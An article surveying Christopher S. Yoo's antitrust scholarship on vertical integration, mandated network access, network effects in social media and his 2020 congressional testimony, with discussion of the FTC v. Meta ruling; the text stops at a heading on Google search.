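# Christopher S. Yoo on antitrust, digital platforms and AI firms

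## From telephone regulation to digital platforms, 2002 to 2019

Christopher S. Yoo is an American legal scholar who works on antitrust, telecommunications and internet law. He holds the Imasogie chair at the University of Pennsylvania, where his professorship covers law, communication and computer science, and he is the founding director of its Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition. According to a profile by Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center in Colorado, he has written more than 130 scholarly works, and his current projects include antitrust liability for high-tech platforms and workable standards for AI. Before teaching, he clerked for Justice Anthony Kennedy and practiced law in Washington under John Roberts, now the chief justice.

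Yoo thinks antitrust law should protect consumers and innovation, and that anyone who alleges harm to them should have to show it. He is skeptical of courts that try to redesign companies. He developed most of these views by studying telephone and cable companies, years before large platforms became the main subject of antitrust politics.

### The law and its vocabulary

US antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, monopolization, and mergers likely to harm competition. Price-fixing among rivals is the clearest example of a forbidden agreement. For a company like AT&T or Facebook, monopolization is the most important offense. Spulber and Yoo (2007), in *Mandating Access to Telecom and the Internet*, explain that courts read section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 as a ban on the conduct by which a firm gains or keeps a monopoly. Having a monopoly is lawful, and so is charging a monopoly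 price. A plaintiff must therefore prove both monopoly power and exclusionary conduct, which means something other than a better product, good business sense or luck. A White House task force in 1968 and a national commission in 1979 both proposed liability without proof of exclusionary conduct. Courts have refused to adopt this approach because they fear that firms will compete less hard if they expect to be punished for winning.

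American courts use the consumer welfare standard to decide whether conduct is harmful. They judge it by its effect on consumers, through price, output, quality and innovation. Oh (2021), in *American Antitrust Criteria and Their Application to the Major Platforms*, reviewed the lawsuits then pending against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google and expected courts to apply the standard in all of them.

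Under this standard, the interests of current and future consumers can conflict. Static efficiency concerns the current prices and costs of existing products. Dynamic efficiency means gains over time from new products, technologies and business models. A court that makes a monopolist share its network at a low price may improve static efficiency but reduce dynamic efficiency, and Yoo objects to forced sharing mostly because of that possibility.

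When a company loses an antitrust case, the court must choose a remedy. A structural remedy changes what the company owns or which businesses it may enter. A conduct remedy leaves the company whole but forbids or requires certain behavior. The decree that broke up AT&T in 1984 contained both. AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies, and those companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. The decree's line-of-business restrictions also kept the local companies out of related markets such as long distance.

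Neo-Brandeisian antitrust, a movement named after Justice Louis Brandeis, rejects the consumer welfare standard as too narrow. Its supporters want the law to limit concentrated private power itself, not only harm to consumers. Their best-known text is *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, which Lina Khan published in 2017 as a law student, four years before she became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. Khan argued that a law focused on short-run prices would miss the power Amazon gained by selling below cost and by running services its rivals depended on. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2019), an admirer, argued more broadly that antitrust policy since Ronald Reagan had let monopolists crush innovation and workers' rights without breaking the law as courts understood it.

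Yoo's main articles of this period, published in 2002, 2007 and 2012, challenged the idea that the owner of an important network will abuse it unless forced to share it. That idea is older than Khan's arguments, and the articles appeared too early to be replies to them.

### Owning more than one stage of production

Vertical integration means that one company operates at several stages of production, as when a cable operator also owns television channels. The worry is that the operator will keep other companies' channels off its system. In *Vertical Integration and Media Regulation in the New Economy*, Yoo (2002) asked whether media conglomerates could harm competition in this way. He used tests from the Chicago School of economists, who had doubted most theories of vertical harm, and from their post-Chicago critics, who had used game theory to look for exceptions. He examined broadcasting,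 cable television and cable modem service, and did not find the market conditions that both schools consider necessary for harm in any of them. He added that integration would probably save money because of these industries' cost structure.

In their 2007 article, Yoo and Daniel Spulber, a professor of management strategy at Northwestern University, explain the reasoning in detail. A firm can hurt competition in a neighboring market only if it has monopoly power in its own market and the neighboring one is concentrated and hard to enter. Suppose a shoe manufacturer with 10% of output buys ten of the hundred independent shoe shops and sells only through those. Its rivals lose ten shops, but the other ninety no longer stock the manufacturer's shoes, so they have room for more of the rivals' shoes. The shoes are sold through different shops, but market shares stay the same.

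After discussing the ability to exclude rivals, Spulber and Yoo question the motive, using an example from an opinion Stephen Breyer wrote before he joined the Supreme Court. A firm has a monopoly on copper ingot, which costs $40 to refine. Turning ingot into pipe costs another $35, and the most profitable price for pipe is $100. If the monopolist makes the pipe itself, it earns 100 − 40 − 35 = $25 a unit. If it sells ingot to competing pipe makers at $65, it earns 65 − 40 = $25, and the pipe still costs 65 + 35 = $100. There is only one monopoly profit in the chain, and the firm can collect all of it without making pipe. So when such a firm does integrate, the more likely reason is efficiency. It might save the cost of reheating the ingot, for example.

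This argument works well for copper, but it depends on several conditions, some of which Spulber and Yoo acknowledge. If a regulator caps the price of ingot, the monopolist has a reason to move into pipe and make up the lost profit there, which was the theory behind the AT&T breakup. The example also assumes that the ingot monopoly is permanent. In a changing industry, the pipe maker may later start making ingot, so the monopolist could gain by shutting it out. That possibility is the central issue for digital platforms. Spulber and Yoo do cite work by the economists Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman on tying as a way to preserve market power in evolving industries, but they use it for its warning against basing enforcement policy on a theoretical possibility.

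They also had evidence from two surveys of empirical studies. In one, four FTC staff members reviewed 17 studies of vertical exclusion and found harm to consumers in only one. The other survey found harm in three of 11 studies, and found that government intervention in vertical arrangements tended to raise prices and costs. Spulber and Yoo conclude that whoever challenges such an arrangement should bear the burden of proof. That seems a fair reading of the studies that existed. But there were few of them, by the second survey's own account, and one of the effects it reports, "shorter hours of operation," suggests that much of this research concerned retail outlets. The studies therefore offer weak support for a presumption about app stores or search engines.

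### Making a network share

The title of the 2007 article refers to *Verizon v. Trinko*, a 2004 Supreme Court decision about a local telephone company's duty to help its competitors. For decades, lower courts had applied an "essential facilities" doctrine, which required the owner of a facility that rivals need and cannot reproduce to let them use it on reasonable terms. The Court neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine, but it warned that forced sharing would turn judges into "central planners" who set prices and quantities. Spulber and Yoo asked how much power to order access remained, and whether every kind of access deserved the same treatment.

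Their main argument against forced access is that it discourages investment and so can preserve the monopoly it was meant to weaken. The companies most likely to build a second network, or to partner with someone who will, are those that have to pay to use the existing bottleneck or cannot use it at all. If they get access at a low regulated price, they no longer need to take that risk. The low price also makes entry less attractive to other companies, and the owner has less reason to improve a facility when it must share the results.

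Spulber and Yoo say that none of this applies where a second network is impossible. They accept that the AT&T decree made sense under the assumption of its time that local telephone service could not support competition. But they argue that courts are poorly placed to notice when that assumption stops being true.

They divide access into five types, according to who gets it and to what:

- Retail access is for final customers.
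- Wholesale access is for competitors that resell the whole service.
- Interconnection joins one network to another.
- Unbundled access lets a competitor lease separate parts of the network.
- Platform access is for firms that sell something complementary, such as a long-distance carrier that needs local lines to reach its callers.

Courts had been most receptive to claims for platform access, but Spulber and Yoo call it the kind of access for which intervention is "the least justified." Sellers of complements make the network more valuable, so its owner usually has little to gain by excluding them.

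Their best evidence of the burden of running such a system came from the AT&T decree. It barred the local companies from nearly everything outside regulated local service, including long distance, information services and equipment manufacturing. As technology changed, the companies asked the court for hundreds of waivers. Requests often took three to four years, and one estimate put the total loss from delay at more than $1 billion. The article's account makes it hard to be confident that a judge can supervise a fast-moving industry by decree.

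The predictions are less secure. Spulber and Yoo pointed to investment in wireless broadband and in internet service over power lines once regulators stopped guaranteeing access to existing networks. Wireless broadband grew enormously, but few people ever used the power-line service. They also argued that a facility is not essential merely because copying it would be expensive and slow, since "late is better than never." That may be true, but customers pay the monopoly price while they wait, and Spulber and Yoo don't explain how to decide when a wait is too long.

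Yoo (2007) applied the same economics of vertical exclusion to network neutrality, the proposal that internet providers treat all content alike. The article grew partly out of testimony at an FTC workshop that February. In a 2012 piece for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he described mandated access as the policy of the 1980s and 1990s and said that regulators, prompted by the courts, had begun to retreat from it.

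### Facebook as a test case

In 2011 the average American spent nearly seven hours a month on Facebook, more than on Google, Yahoo!, YouTube, Microsoft and Wikipedia combined, and the company went public in 2012 at a valuation of over $100 billion. In *When Antitrust Met Facebook*, Yoo (2012) treated the antitrust attention that followed as something of a rite of passage that IBM, AT&T, Microsoft and Google had already gone through. He asked whether a leading social network would meet the two requirements of a monopolization claim, market power and exclusionary conduct.

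The most likely source of market power was network effects, the rise in a product's value to each user as more people use it. They had been decisive in the government's case against Microsoft, but Yoo argued that they should not be treated as a basis for market power in social networking. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Social Media Sites Engaging in Anti-Competitive Conduct?* (2013), he reasoned that people care about a core group of friends, regardless of how many members the network has. More connections also mean a crowded newsfeed and having to sort contacts into groups. Past some point, growth may not make the network more valuable to a given user, and may even make it less valuable.

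On exclusionary conduct, Yoo looked at data portability, a user's ability to take their data from one service to another in usable form. Facebook had blocked a Google tool that imported information about a user's friends into Google's own network. Yoo argued that exclusive data can improve a service. A list of friends contains information about other people, and he argued that free copying would let outsiders get around privacy settings. He also thought a standard data format would threaten the way social networks are built. According to The Regulatory Review, he would leave refusals to share data alone unless they involved deception or lacked any business justification, and he compared networks like Facebook to a "natural monopoly," a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could.

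That comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because if network effects give Facebook no market power, it is not a monopoly of any kind. The comparison does work as a fallback, since section 2 does not punish a monopoly that arises from the nature of the market. But the 2007 article describes rate regulation and access duties as the traditional response to a market where competition cannot work, and Yoo presumably did not want those for Facebook.

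He also examined two early lawsuits. In *LiveUniverse, Inc. v. MySpace, Inc.* (2007), a smaller company sued MySpace in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, unsuccessfully accusing it of monopolizing both social networking sites and the advertising on them. The other, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, was a dispute with a company that gathered a user's accounts on several networks in one place. According to an abstract posted by Sokol, another antitrust scholar, Yoo drew the general lesson that a claim needs a coherent economic theory and empirical evidence, and that courts that accept less risk "protecting competitors instead of competition."

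Later events have supported parts of this argument. The alleged monopolist of 2007 was MySpace, which Facebook overtook within a few years. *Network Effects in Action* (Yoo, 2020) cites this episode against the assumption that an early lead lasts. Facebook's rise also fits Yoo's account of core friends, because the site did not need as many users as MySpace to be useful on a campus. Conlow (2023) remembers that in 2005 it was free and open only to college students, and a newcomer in Iowa could use it to look up future roommates a thousand miles away. TikTok grew even faster. Reason, a libertarian magazine, put its American users at about 11 million in 2018 and 100 million in 2020.

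The claim about market power is more doubtful. A few close friends can keep someone on a network as effectively as a large number of users can. Someone who joins for thirty particular people gains little from a rival with a hundred million strangers, and the thirty have to move more or less together. A freshman class can do that, but it is much harder for adults whose circles overlap with everyone else's. The FTC took the opposite view from Yoo in its 2021 amended complaint against Facebook, alleging that "strong network effects" protected a monopoly in personal social networking. It cited Facebook's profits of more than $29 billion in the previous year and noted that the next-largest service, Snapchat, had tens of millions fewer monthly users. Those figures show that Facebook was large and profitable, but not that network effects were the reason.

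Privacy has also supported arguments on both sides. In 2012 Yoo treated it as a justification for keeping data inside a platform. Dina Srinivasan, a former advertising executive, centered her case against Facebook on privacy in a 2019 law review article, *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*. She argued that Facebook had won users with promises of privacy and, once it faced less competition, collected far more data than they would have accepted earlier. Because worse privacy is worse quality, this is a claim of consumer harm that fits within the consumer welfare standard. It is also the sort of theory Yoo had asked plaintiffs to produce, though evidence for it is harder to gather than evidence of a price increase.

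By September 2019 the argument had reached Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2019), in *Antitrust and "Big Tech"*, listed data-portability rules, interoperability standards, nondiscrimination requirements and separation regimes among the proposals for regulating large technology companies. Most of these closely resembled provisions of the AT&T decree.

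## Why network effects do not prove monopoly: the 2020 argument and its test in court

In 2019, expert groups in Australia, Britain, the European Union and the United States published reports on digital platforms. The American report came from the Stigler Center, a research institute at the University of Chicago. According to *Does Antitrust Have Digital Blind Spots*, an article in the South Carolina Law Review, reformers at the time thought important online markets were becoming "winner-take-all" or close to it, with Google winning search, Facebook social media and Amazon shopping. They believed that network effects, large stores of data and economies of scale then protected the winners from competition.

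The argument about network effects is that people join the network their friends already use, so a small lead grows until the market tips to a single winner. After that, nobody wants to be the first to leave, even for a better service. Evans and Schmalensee (2017), two economists whom Yoo cites, describe how competition authorities came to worry that a firm might cheat to win the market, and that even a firm that won fairly might keep its monopoly for good. But users can also gain from concentration. The Economic Report of the President (2023) notes that it is convenient to have all one's friends on the same website.

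Yoo replied in *Network Effects in Action*, published in November 2020, a month before the FTC sued Facebook. He accepts that network effects exist and that the reports acknowledged some ambiguity about them, but he thinks the reports put too much weight on the winner-take-all story. In his view, network effects are evidence of market power only once someone shows that they protect the leader in a particular market.

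### What a larger network is worth

How much protection a leader gets depends on how quickly a network's value grows with its number of users, *n*. Yoo compares four formulas.

Under Sarnoff's law, a network's value is proportional to its number of users, *n*. This suits advertising, because an advertiser pays to reach an audience whose members don't need to reach each other. Under Metcalfe's law, named after the inventor of Ethernet, value is proportional to the number of possible pairs of users. Each user can connect to *n* − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives (*n*² − *n*)/2. Under Reed's law, value is proportional to the number of possible groups, 2 to the power *n*, so each new user doubles the network's value.

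The formula based on Zipf's law assumes that a user's most valuable contact is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. In a network of *n* users, those values add up to roughly log *n* for each user, so the whole network is worth roughly *n* log *n*.

Suppose an established network has 100 users and a new one has 50. The table shows how many times more valuable the larger network is, in total and per user.

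| Formula | Value with *n* users | Total value, 100 users against 50 | Value per user, 100 against 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff | *n* | 2.0 times | 1.0 times |
| Zipf | *n* log *n* | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Metcalfe | (*n*² − *n*)/2 | 4.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Reed | 2ⁿ | about 10¹⁵ times | about 6 × 10¹⁴ times |

Value per user matters most for entry because people compare it when choosing a network. Under Metcalfe's law, the new network has to offer something else worth as much as its connections, or pay people to join. Under *n* log *n*, the gap is only about 18%, and it shrinks as both networks grow, to about 4% with 100 million users against 50 million. Under Sarnoff's law, users lose nothing by choosing the smaller network, though advertisers still reach half as many people.

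Yoo doubts that one formula could fit search engines, social media and online shops. He also doubts, as he did in 2012, that a network's value keeps rising forever. Metcalfe conceded in 1995 that someone able to reach 50 million people might not have much to say to each of them. Metcalfe originally wanted to show why a new network must reach a critical mass quickly.

If a few contacts matter most, a new company can start with a small cluster of people who need each other. OpenTable, a restaurant booking service, succeeded after it concentrated on signing up enough restaurants in four cities. A ride-hailing passenger cares about how many drivers there are in one city, not worldwide.

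The statistical tests help Yoo less than this reasoning does. Metcalfe found that his own law fitted Facebook's data better than Zipf's, and researchers using data from Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent confirmed the result. Another team found that seven uses of the internet followed Metcalfe's law and two followed Zipf's, but a later analysis disputed this. A study of the market value of 38 public companies favored Zipf's law, but market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn, which may differ from what users get out of it. Yoo fairly concludes that the research is too new to support a presumption, but several of the tests he reports favor Metcalfe's law, under which entry is harder.

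### Too slow or too quick to switch

When a person moves to a new network, the people already on it gain a contact and those still on the old network lose one. The person moving has little reason to consider either effect.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that when people ignore the benefit their switching brings to the new network, they may stay with an old technology even though everyone would be better off switching. They called this excess inertia. Excess momentum occurs when people ignore the loss to those left behind and switch even though the total cost exceeds the total benefit. Yoo argues that the early literature on network effects largely overlooked how they can speed up a leader's decline, as each departure makes the old network less useful and gives others a reason to leave. He lists America Online, MSN Messenger, Friendster, Myspace and Orkut as companies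 that declined this way.

We can't determine from theory alone which effect is larger, but the two can operate at different times. Inertia protects a leader while almost everyone is still on the network, and momentum becomes important once many people have started to leave. A network could therefore be very safe for ten years and then collapse within two. Yoo is right that such a collapse is possible, but that doesn't mean the leader lacked market power during the ten years.

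### What a plaintiff would have to show

Yoo describes five features of a market that make harm from network effects more plausible:

- **The market is concentrated.** If five equal networks connect with one another, a network that cuts itself off loses access to four-fifths of all users. A dominant network loses much less.
- **New products are only slightly better.** Sega overcame Nintendo's large base of players by selling a 16-bit console against an 8-bit one.
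- **Demand is growing slowly.** In a fast-growing market, most future users have not chosen a network yet, so today's market shares matter less.
- **Users want the same thing.** Apple's computers survived beside IBM's more widely used ones because some buyers cared more about the design than about the size of the network.
- **No customer is large enough to settle the outcome.** The contest between Blu-ray and HD-DVD ended quickly after Walmart chose Blu-ray.

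Regulators have already used the reasoning about concentration. The Federal Communications Commission declined to order wireless companies to connect with each other because none was dominant, but it made MCI sell its internet backbone business before WorldCom could buy the company. The argument has one exception, which is that two networks of equal size may refuse to connect and compete for the whole market, though customers can benefit from low prices while they do.

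The concentration condition will rule out few cases against large platforms, since agencies mostly sue companies that already look dominant. The other four conditions are more useful because they show a court what to investigate, and a plaintiff could find evidence on each.

Yoo bases his claim about the importance of quality on a study by Gerald Tellis and two colleagues of 19 products and services related to personal computers. They found that market leadership changed often and that improvements in quality drove the changes. Network effects also influenced market share, but less than quality did. The study is better evidence than a list of famous failures because it covers a group of products and directly compares the influence of quality and network effects. But it also found that network effects may delay a better product's success. That delay harms customers, and Yoo says little about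 how long it might last.

### Using several networks at once

Multihoming means using several competing services at once. In Yoo's example, people have accounts with both Uber and Lyft, so Uber's early lead did not keep Lyft out. Likewise, America Online could not dominate instant messaging when its users could sign up for other services too.

A gateway connects two networks or makes their products compatible. Microsoft's Word could open WordPerfect files, and Excel could read Lotus 1-2-3 files, so new customers did not have to abandon their old work. A perfect gateway turns separate networks into one large network, so the size of each no longer matters. Yoo acknowledges that an imperfect gateway has an ambiguous effect on welfare.

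But a leading firm can often close the gateway. Facebook did this when it blocked Google's import tool, and Yoo defended that decision in the 2012 article that his chapter's discussion of gateways draws on. A court cannot count a closed gateway as a limit on the firm's power, whatever the firm's reasons for closing it.

American Express illustrates both the strength and the limits of multihoming. Yoo presents the company as a small network that survived by attracting valuable customers. He writes that it won more than a quarter of credit card transactions with 88% fewer cardholders and roughly 30% fewer merchants than Visa and MasterCard.

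Justice Thomas (2018), in *Ohio v. Am. Express Co*, gave the figures behind this claim. American Express had 26.4% of the market by transaction volume. It had 53 million cards in circulation, against more than 432 million for Visa and MasterCard combined. About 6.4 million locations accepted it, nearly 3 million fewer than accepted the other networks. Yoo's percentages are about right, but they refer to cards and locations, not cardholders and merchants, and the 88% compares American Express with Visa and MasterCard combined. The same figures imply that an American Express card carried about three times the volume of an average Visa or MasterCard card, which supports his point about valuable customers.

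But Thomas also noted that the vast majority of American Express cardholders had a Visa or MasterCard as well. They could carry the less widely accepted card without much risk. So the company's success is better evidence that a small network can survive when people use several networks at once (multihoming) than that it can survive when they have to choose one.

The lawsuit concerned American Express contracts that limited the benefits of multihoming for merchants by forbidding them to steer customers toward a cheaper card at the checkout. The Supreme Court ruled for the company. According to Justia's summary of the decision, *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018), evidence of higher merchant fees was not enough. The plaintiffs had to show that the contracts had raised the cost of card transactions above a competitive level, reduced their number, or otherwise stifled competition. Yoo favors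 a similar burden of proof.

### How the Bell System regained control

Yoo disagrees with a common account of the telephone's early history, which explains it through network effects. In that account, the Bell System refused to connect its lines with those of independent companies, and customers had to join Bell because it had the larger network.

From 1893 to 1907, the independents built lines in small cities, suburbs and rural areas that Bell had neglected. By 1907 they had 51% of the market, according to one estimate Yoo cites. Another source in his footnotes lists 3.0 million lines for the independents and 3.1 million for Bell. By either count, they could have matched Bell by joining together. Most calls were local, and in much of the Midwest the independents had the larger local network. They did not want to connect with Bell either.

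Bell began to recover only after it changed its policy in 1907. It bought independent companies. If an owner would not sell, Bell offered to leave the area if the independent stayed within a small territory and connected only to Bell's long-distance network. Bell also accepted price regulation and insisted on protection from new competitors in return. Congress later moved review of telephone mergers from the antitrust authorities to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which approved nearly all of them.

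This is a persuasive argument that refusing to connect did not create the monopoly by itself, but it is less clear that network effects were unimportant. The independents presumably accepted Bell's terms partly because its long-distance network was valuable to them. The history also gives a reason for strict merger control. Yoo describes Bell's purchases and its division of territory as classic anticompetitive strategies, and a platform that buys its rivals could follow the same path.

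### Young markets and mature ones

Most of the displaced market leaders Yoo cites lost their position while their markets were still growing fast. Google arrived in 1998, a few years after the number of American internet users began to rise quickly. Facebook passed Myspace when many people had yet to join any social network. Nokia's Symbian system lost to the iPhone and Android early in the spread of smartphones, and many of the software examples date from when people were still buying their first personal computers.

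Yoo uses market growth to explain some of these cases, including Google and Facebook, so they are weak evidence about a market where nearly everyone has already chosen a service. The list also includes few leaders that kept their position, so it can show that leaders are sometimes displaced but not how often. A better test would be a company that entered after an established network had signed up most of the population. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, comes close.

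### FTC v. Meta

TikTok was central to *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued the decision on November 18, 2025, after a trial of more than six weeks, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The FTC had accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of keeping a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The agency had allowed both purchases at the time.

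Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not proved that the company had a monopoly at the time of the trial. The FTC had sued under a statute that allows an injunction only against a current or imminent violation. Boasberg did not decide whether Meta had been a monopolist when it made the purchases, or whether the purchases were anticompetitive.

The main dispute was over which apps compete with one another. The FTC's proposed market contained Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta wanted to add TikTok and YouTube. Courts usually ask whether a single owner of all the products in a proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5%. Since these apps are free, Boasberg asked whether the owner could profitably make them about 5% worse, for example by adding advertisements. If so many users would then spend their time on TikTok instead that the change would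 be unprofitable, TikTok belonged in the market.

No one had measured that directly, so he relied on several kinds of evidence about what people did when an app became costly or unavailable:

- John List, an economist working for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut their use by about two-thirds. Those who gave up time on Instagram moved the most time to YouTube, then Facebook, then TikTok.
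- When Meta's apps went down for several hours in 2021, TikTok gained the most use and YouTube came next. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok.
- India banned TikTok in 2020. Nine months later, Indians spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. In a weighted group of similar countries, Facebook use had not changed and Instagram use had risen only about 25%.
- When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58% to 72% more than on earlier weekends, and Facebook 10% to 12% more.

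After List also corrected for the large amount of time people spend on popular apps anyway, TikTok was the closest substitute for Instagram.

Boasberg acknowledged the weaknesses of this evidence. A ban removes an app entirely, which is different from making it slightly worse, and India is a different market. But the results were consistent, and the FTC offered no measurements of substitution of its own. With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in the market. Without YouTube it had 54%, which was still too low for a monopoly under earlier decisions.

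In its best reply, the FTC compared Meta to the only supermarket in a town. If the supermarket starts selling pet food, it has to compete with pet shops, but people still have nowhere else to buy groceries. Similarly, Meta might compete with TikTok for videos and still have a monopoly in helping people keep up with friends. Boasberg answered that people had started leaving Meta's apps for TikTok before Meta added its own short videos, and that Americans now spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at friends' content. His answer is strong on how people spend their time but weaker on whether the remaining friend content has a good substitute, since someone can spend an hour on TikTok and still miss news from a cousin.

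The decision closely matches Yoo's method. Boasberg looked at what users did and would not infer monopoly power from Meta's high profits. Because most people had several of the apps (multihoming), he measured market share mainly by time spent instead of number of users. TikTok had also entered a mature market. About 240 million Americans now use Facebook each month, out of perhaps 250 to 300 million over the age of 13.

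Boasberg's ruling gives less support to Yoo's specific claim that network effects are a poor basis for market power in social networking. Boasberg discussed network effects only briefly. He accepted that TikTok or YouTube would need many people using it socially to reproduce a traditional social network, but said that both already had the users and that friends had become less important to the experience. TikTok had grown by recommending videos based on a person's interests, so a new user could enjoy it without any friends there. This fits Yoo's theory, which allows for a technical improvement large enough to overcome a leader's advantage. But the improvement worked by making the friend network less relevant, so TikTok's growth doesn't show whether anyone could have beaten Facebook at connecting friends.

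The FTC has appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In August 2026, Meta defended the ruling by pointing to the small share of friends' posts in its feeds, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also urged the judges not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. In early October, the FTC was still asking the court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

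## Breakups and forced interoperability: the 2020 testimony and the Google case

Judge Boasberg found that Meta had no monopoly, so he didn't have to decide whether it should sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Yoo had taken up that kind of question five years earlier. On October 1, 2020, he testified before the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, which had been investigating digital markets. The committee's *Majority Staff Report and Recommendations* (2020) came out within days and recommended structural separation, line-of-business restrictions, interoperability, and a return to the "antimonopoly goals" of antitrust law.

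Yoo had already argued against most of this. In *Testimony of Christopher S. Yoo*, Yoo (2020) asked the subcommittee to keep in mind that antitrust law should protect consumers over competitors and promote innovation, and that many remedies "work far worse in practice than they sound in theory." He then applied both principles to line-of-business restrictions and to mandated data portability and interoperability.

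### Keeping a company to one business

A line-of-business restriction might bar the owner of an online marketplace from selling its own goods there. The House staff wanted such rules to reduce conflicts of interest, since a platform that competes with the businesses it hosts has a reason to favor itself. Yoo replied that companies constantly decide whether to make something or buy it. He said surveys of the research had found that vertical integration helps consumers or makes no difference in the vast majority of cases.

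Those surveys include the one by FTC staff that he and Spulber had used in 2007. They are good evidence that most vertical integration is harmless, but they cover many firms without monopoly power, so their average results are a poor guide to the few dominant platforms that the House proposals concerned.

In 2021 the economists Marissa Beck and Fiona Scott Morton reviewed the studies of vertical mergers and found the results too mixed to justify a presumption that such mergers are beneficial. Steven Salop, an economist at Georgetown's law school, had argued in 2018 that enforcement against vertical mergers was too weak, particularly where economies of scale and network effects make market power last. Their work weakens Yoo's presumption, though it doesn't show that a flat ban would do better than judging each case. It also concerns mergers, and many platform businesses were built by their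 owners rather than acquired.

Yoo also doubted that anyone could write a workable rule. The boundary between two lines of business is hard to define, and courts would have to apply the rule to technologies that its drafters had not foreseen. He said the telephone-era restrictions had cost consumers over $1 billion a year, citing a 1997 paper by the economist Jerry Hausman on how regulation affected new telephone services. In 2007, Spulber and Yoo had cited an estimate of a much smaller loss, over $1 billion in total, from delays in granting waivers. Yoo did not estimate what customers gained when the decree stopped local monopolies from favoring their own long-distance service, so his figure doesn't show whether the restrictions did more harm than good.

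A fixed rule has the advantage that a court would not have to investigate whether each practice unfairly favored the platform. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search Antitrust* (2025) describes one such rule, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a bill from the 2021–22 Congress that would have barred large platforms from owning certain related businesses. The Congressional Research Service calls this a blunter tool that may be easier to administer but is more likely to forbid harmless or useful conduct. The bill also covered any business that creates a "conflict of interest," a phrase that would bring back much of the difficulty Yoo described.

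His best example is the smartphone. In 2005, Palm, BlackBerry, Symbian and Microsoft dominated the American market for mobile operating systems. Apple entered in 2007 with a system built into its own phones, and Google followed in 2008 with Android, which was free to phone makers. Both companies had moved beyond their original businesses, and smartphone sales grew about 50% a year for the next five years.

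The example is even stronger than Yoo made it. Google already received 80% of American search queries in 2009, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), so a rule confining dominant platforms to one business might well have kept it out of phones. Android brought competition to phones, but it later helped Google limit competition in search. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to put its search box on the home screen and preinstall its Chrome browser, and a federal court found that this shut out rival search engines in practice.

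Yoo does not reject every structural remedy. His 2020 chapter explains why the Federal Communications Commission made MCI sell its internet backbone business before WorldCom could buy the company in 1998. The commission worried that the merged company would dominate the backbone, the main lines that carry traffic between networks. It declined to also require the merged company to connect with others. In Yoo's account, the sale kept the market competitive enough to make such forced interoperability unnecessary. This was an easier case than most because the commission acted before the businesses had combined.

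### Moving data and connecting services

Yoo told the subcommittee that Google and Facebook already let users take their data elsewhere and that consumers almost never do. Consumers may be content where they are, but the low demand could equally mean that data portability is of little use without interoperability, since a file of old posts does little for someone whose friends have stayed behind.

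He thought a stronger mandate would require a common data format. Companies organize their data in very different ways, and converting it is usually too expensive. They would fight over whose format became the standard, and the losers would be at a serious disadvantage. The structure of data also determines what people can do with it, so a fixed format would rule out some future products.

These are real drawbacks, but interoperability does not always require a common format. Yoo's chapter mentions that Word could open WordPerfect files, and neither company had to adopt the other's format for that.

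Interoperability is harder because each system must also know how the other will respond in different situations. Drawing on the economist Gerald Faulhaber, Yoo argued that a mandate needs a fairly simple interface, one that calls for little information and that can be monitored without much trouble. His example of a successful mandate is the FCC's Part 68 rules, which let customers attach their own equipment to the telephone network. His examples of failure are the unbundled network elements that a 1996 law required local telephone companies to lease to competitors, and the CableCARD, a device meant to let people use set-top boxes that did not come from their cable company.

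Three examples are too few to establish how often mandates fail, and Yoo said only that data "seems" to need a complicated interface. His conditions are more useful than his examples because they can be used to distinguish between proposals. A rule requiring two apps to exchange text messages might meet them, but a rule requiring that a rival be able to reproduce a whole newsfeed probably wouldn't.

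Herbert Hovenkamp, a prominent antitrust scholar and Yoo's colleague at Pennsylvania, shares Yoo's doubts about breakups but sees interoperability as the better alternative. Splitting a network can destroy the benefits users get from its size, while connecting it to rivals extends those benefits to the rivals' customers. Yoo's account of gateways contains the same idea. They disagree mostly about whether courts and regulators can make such connections work, and the answer is likely to vary with the product.

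Hovenkamp's position also shows a gap in the testimony. If Congress gave up both line-of-business restrictions and forced interoperability, courts would be left mainly with orders to stop the illegal conduct. Yoo did not say what courts should do when stopping the conduct won't remove a lasting advantage the monopolist has already gained.

### The goals of antitrust

Yoo closed by warning against using antitrust law to reduce poverty, strengthen labor or slow climate change. He called it a "relatively blunt instrument" and said any one law can solve only a limited number of problems. At the same hearing, Teachout (2020), in *Testimony of Zephyr Teachout, Fordham Law School*, emphasized the democratic dangers of unchecked corporate power, which she traced to the country's early days.

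Yoo's warning doesn't fully answer Teachout. Someone can agree that antitrust is a bad tool for climate policy and still think its proper subject is private power over markets. But Teachout's approach would give judges no obvious way to tell when a company has become too powerful, whereas effects on price and quality can at least sometimes be measured. The government's largest victory since then did not depend on any new goal.

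### How Google kept its monopoly in search

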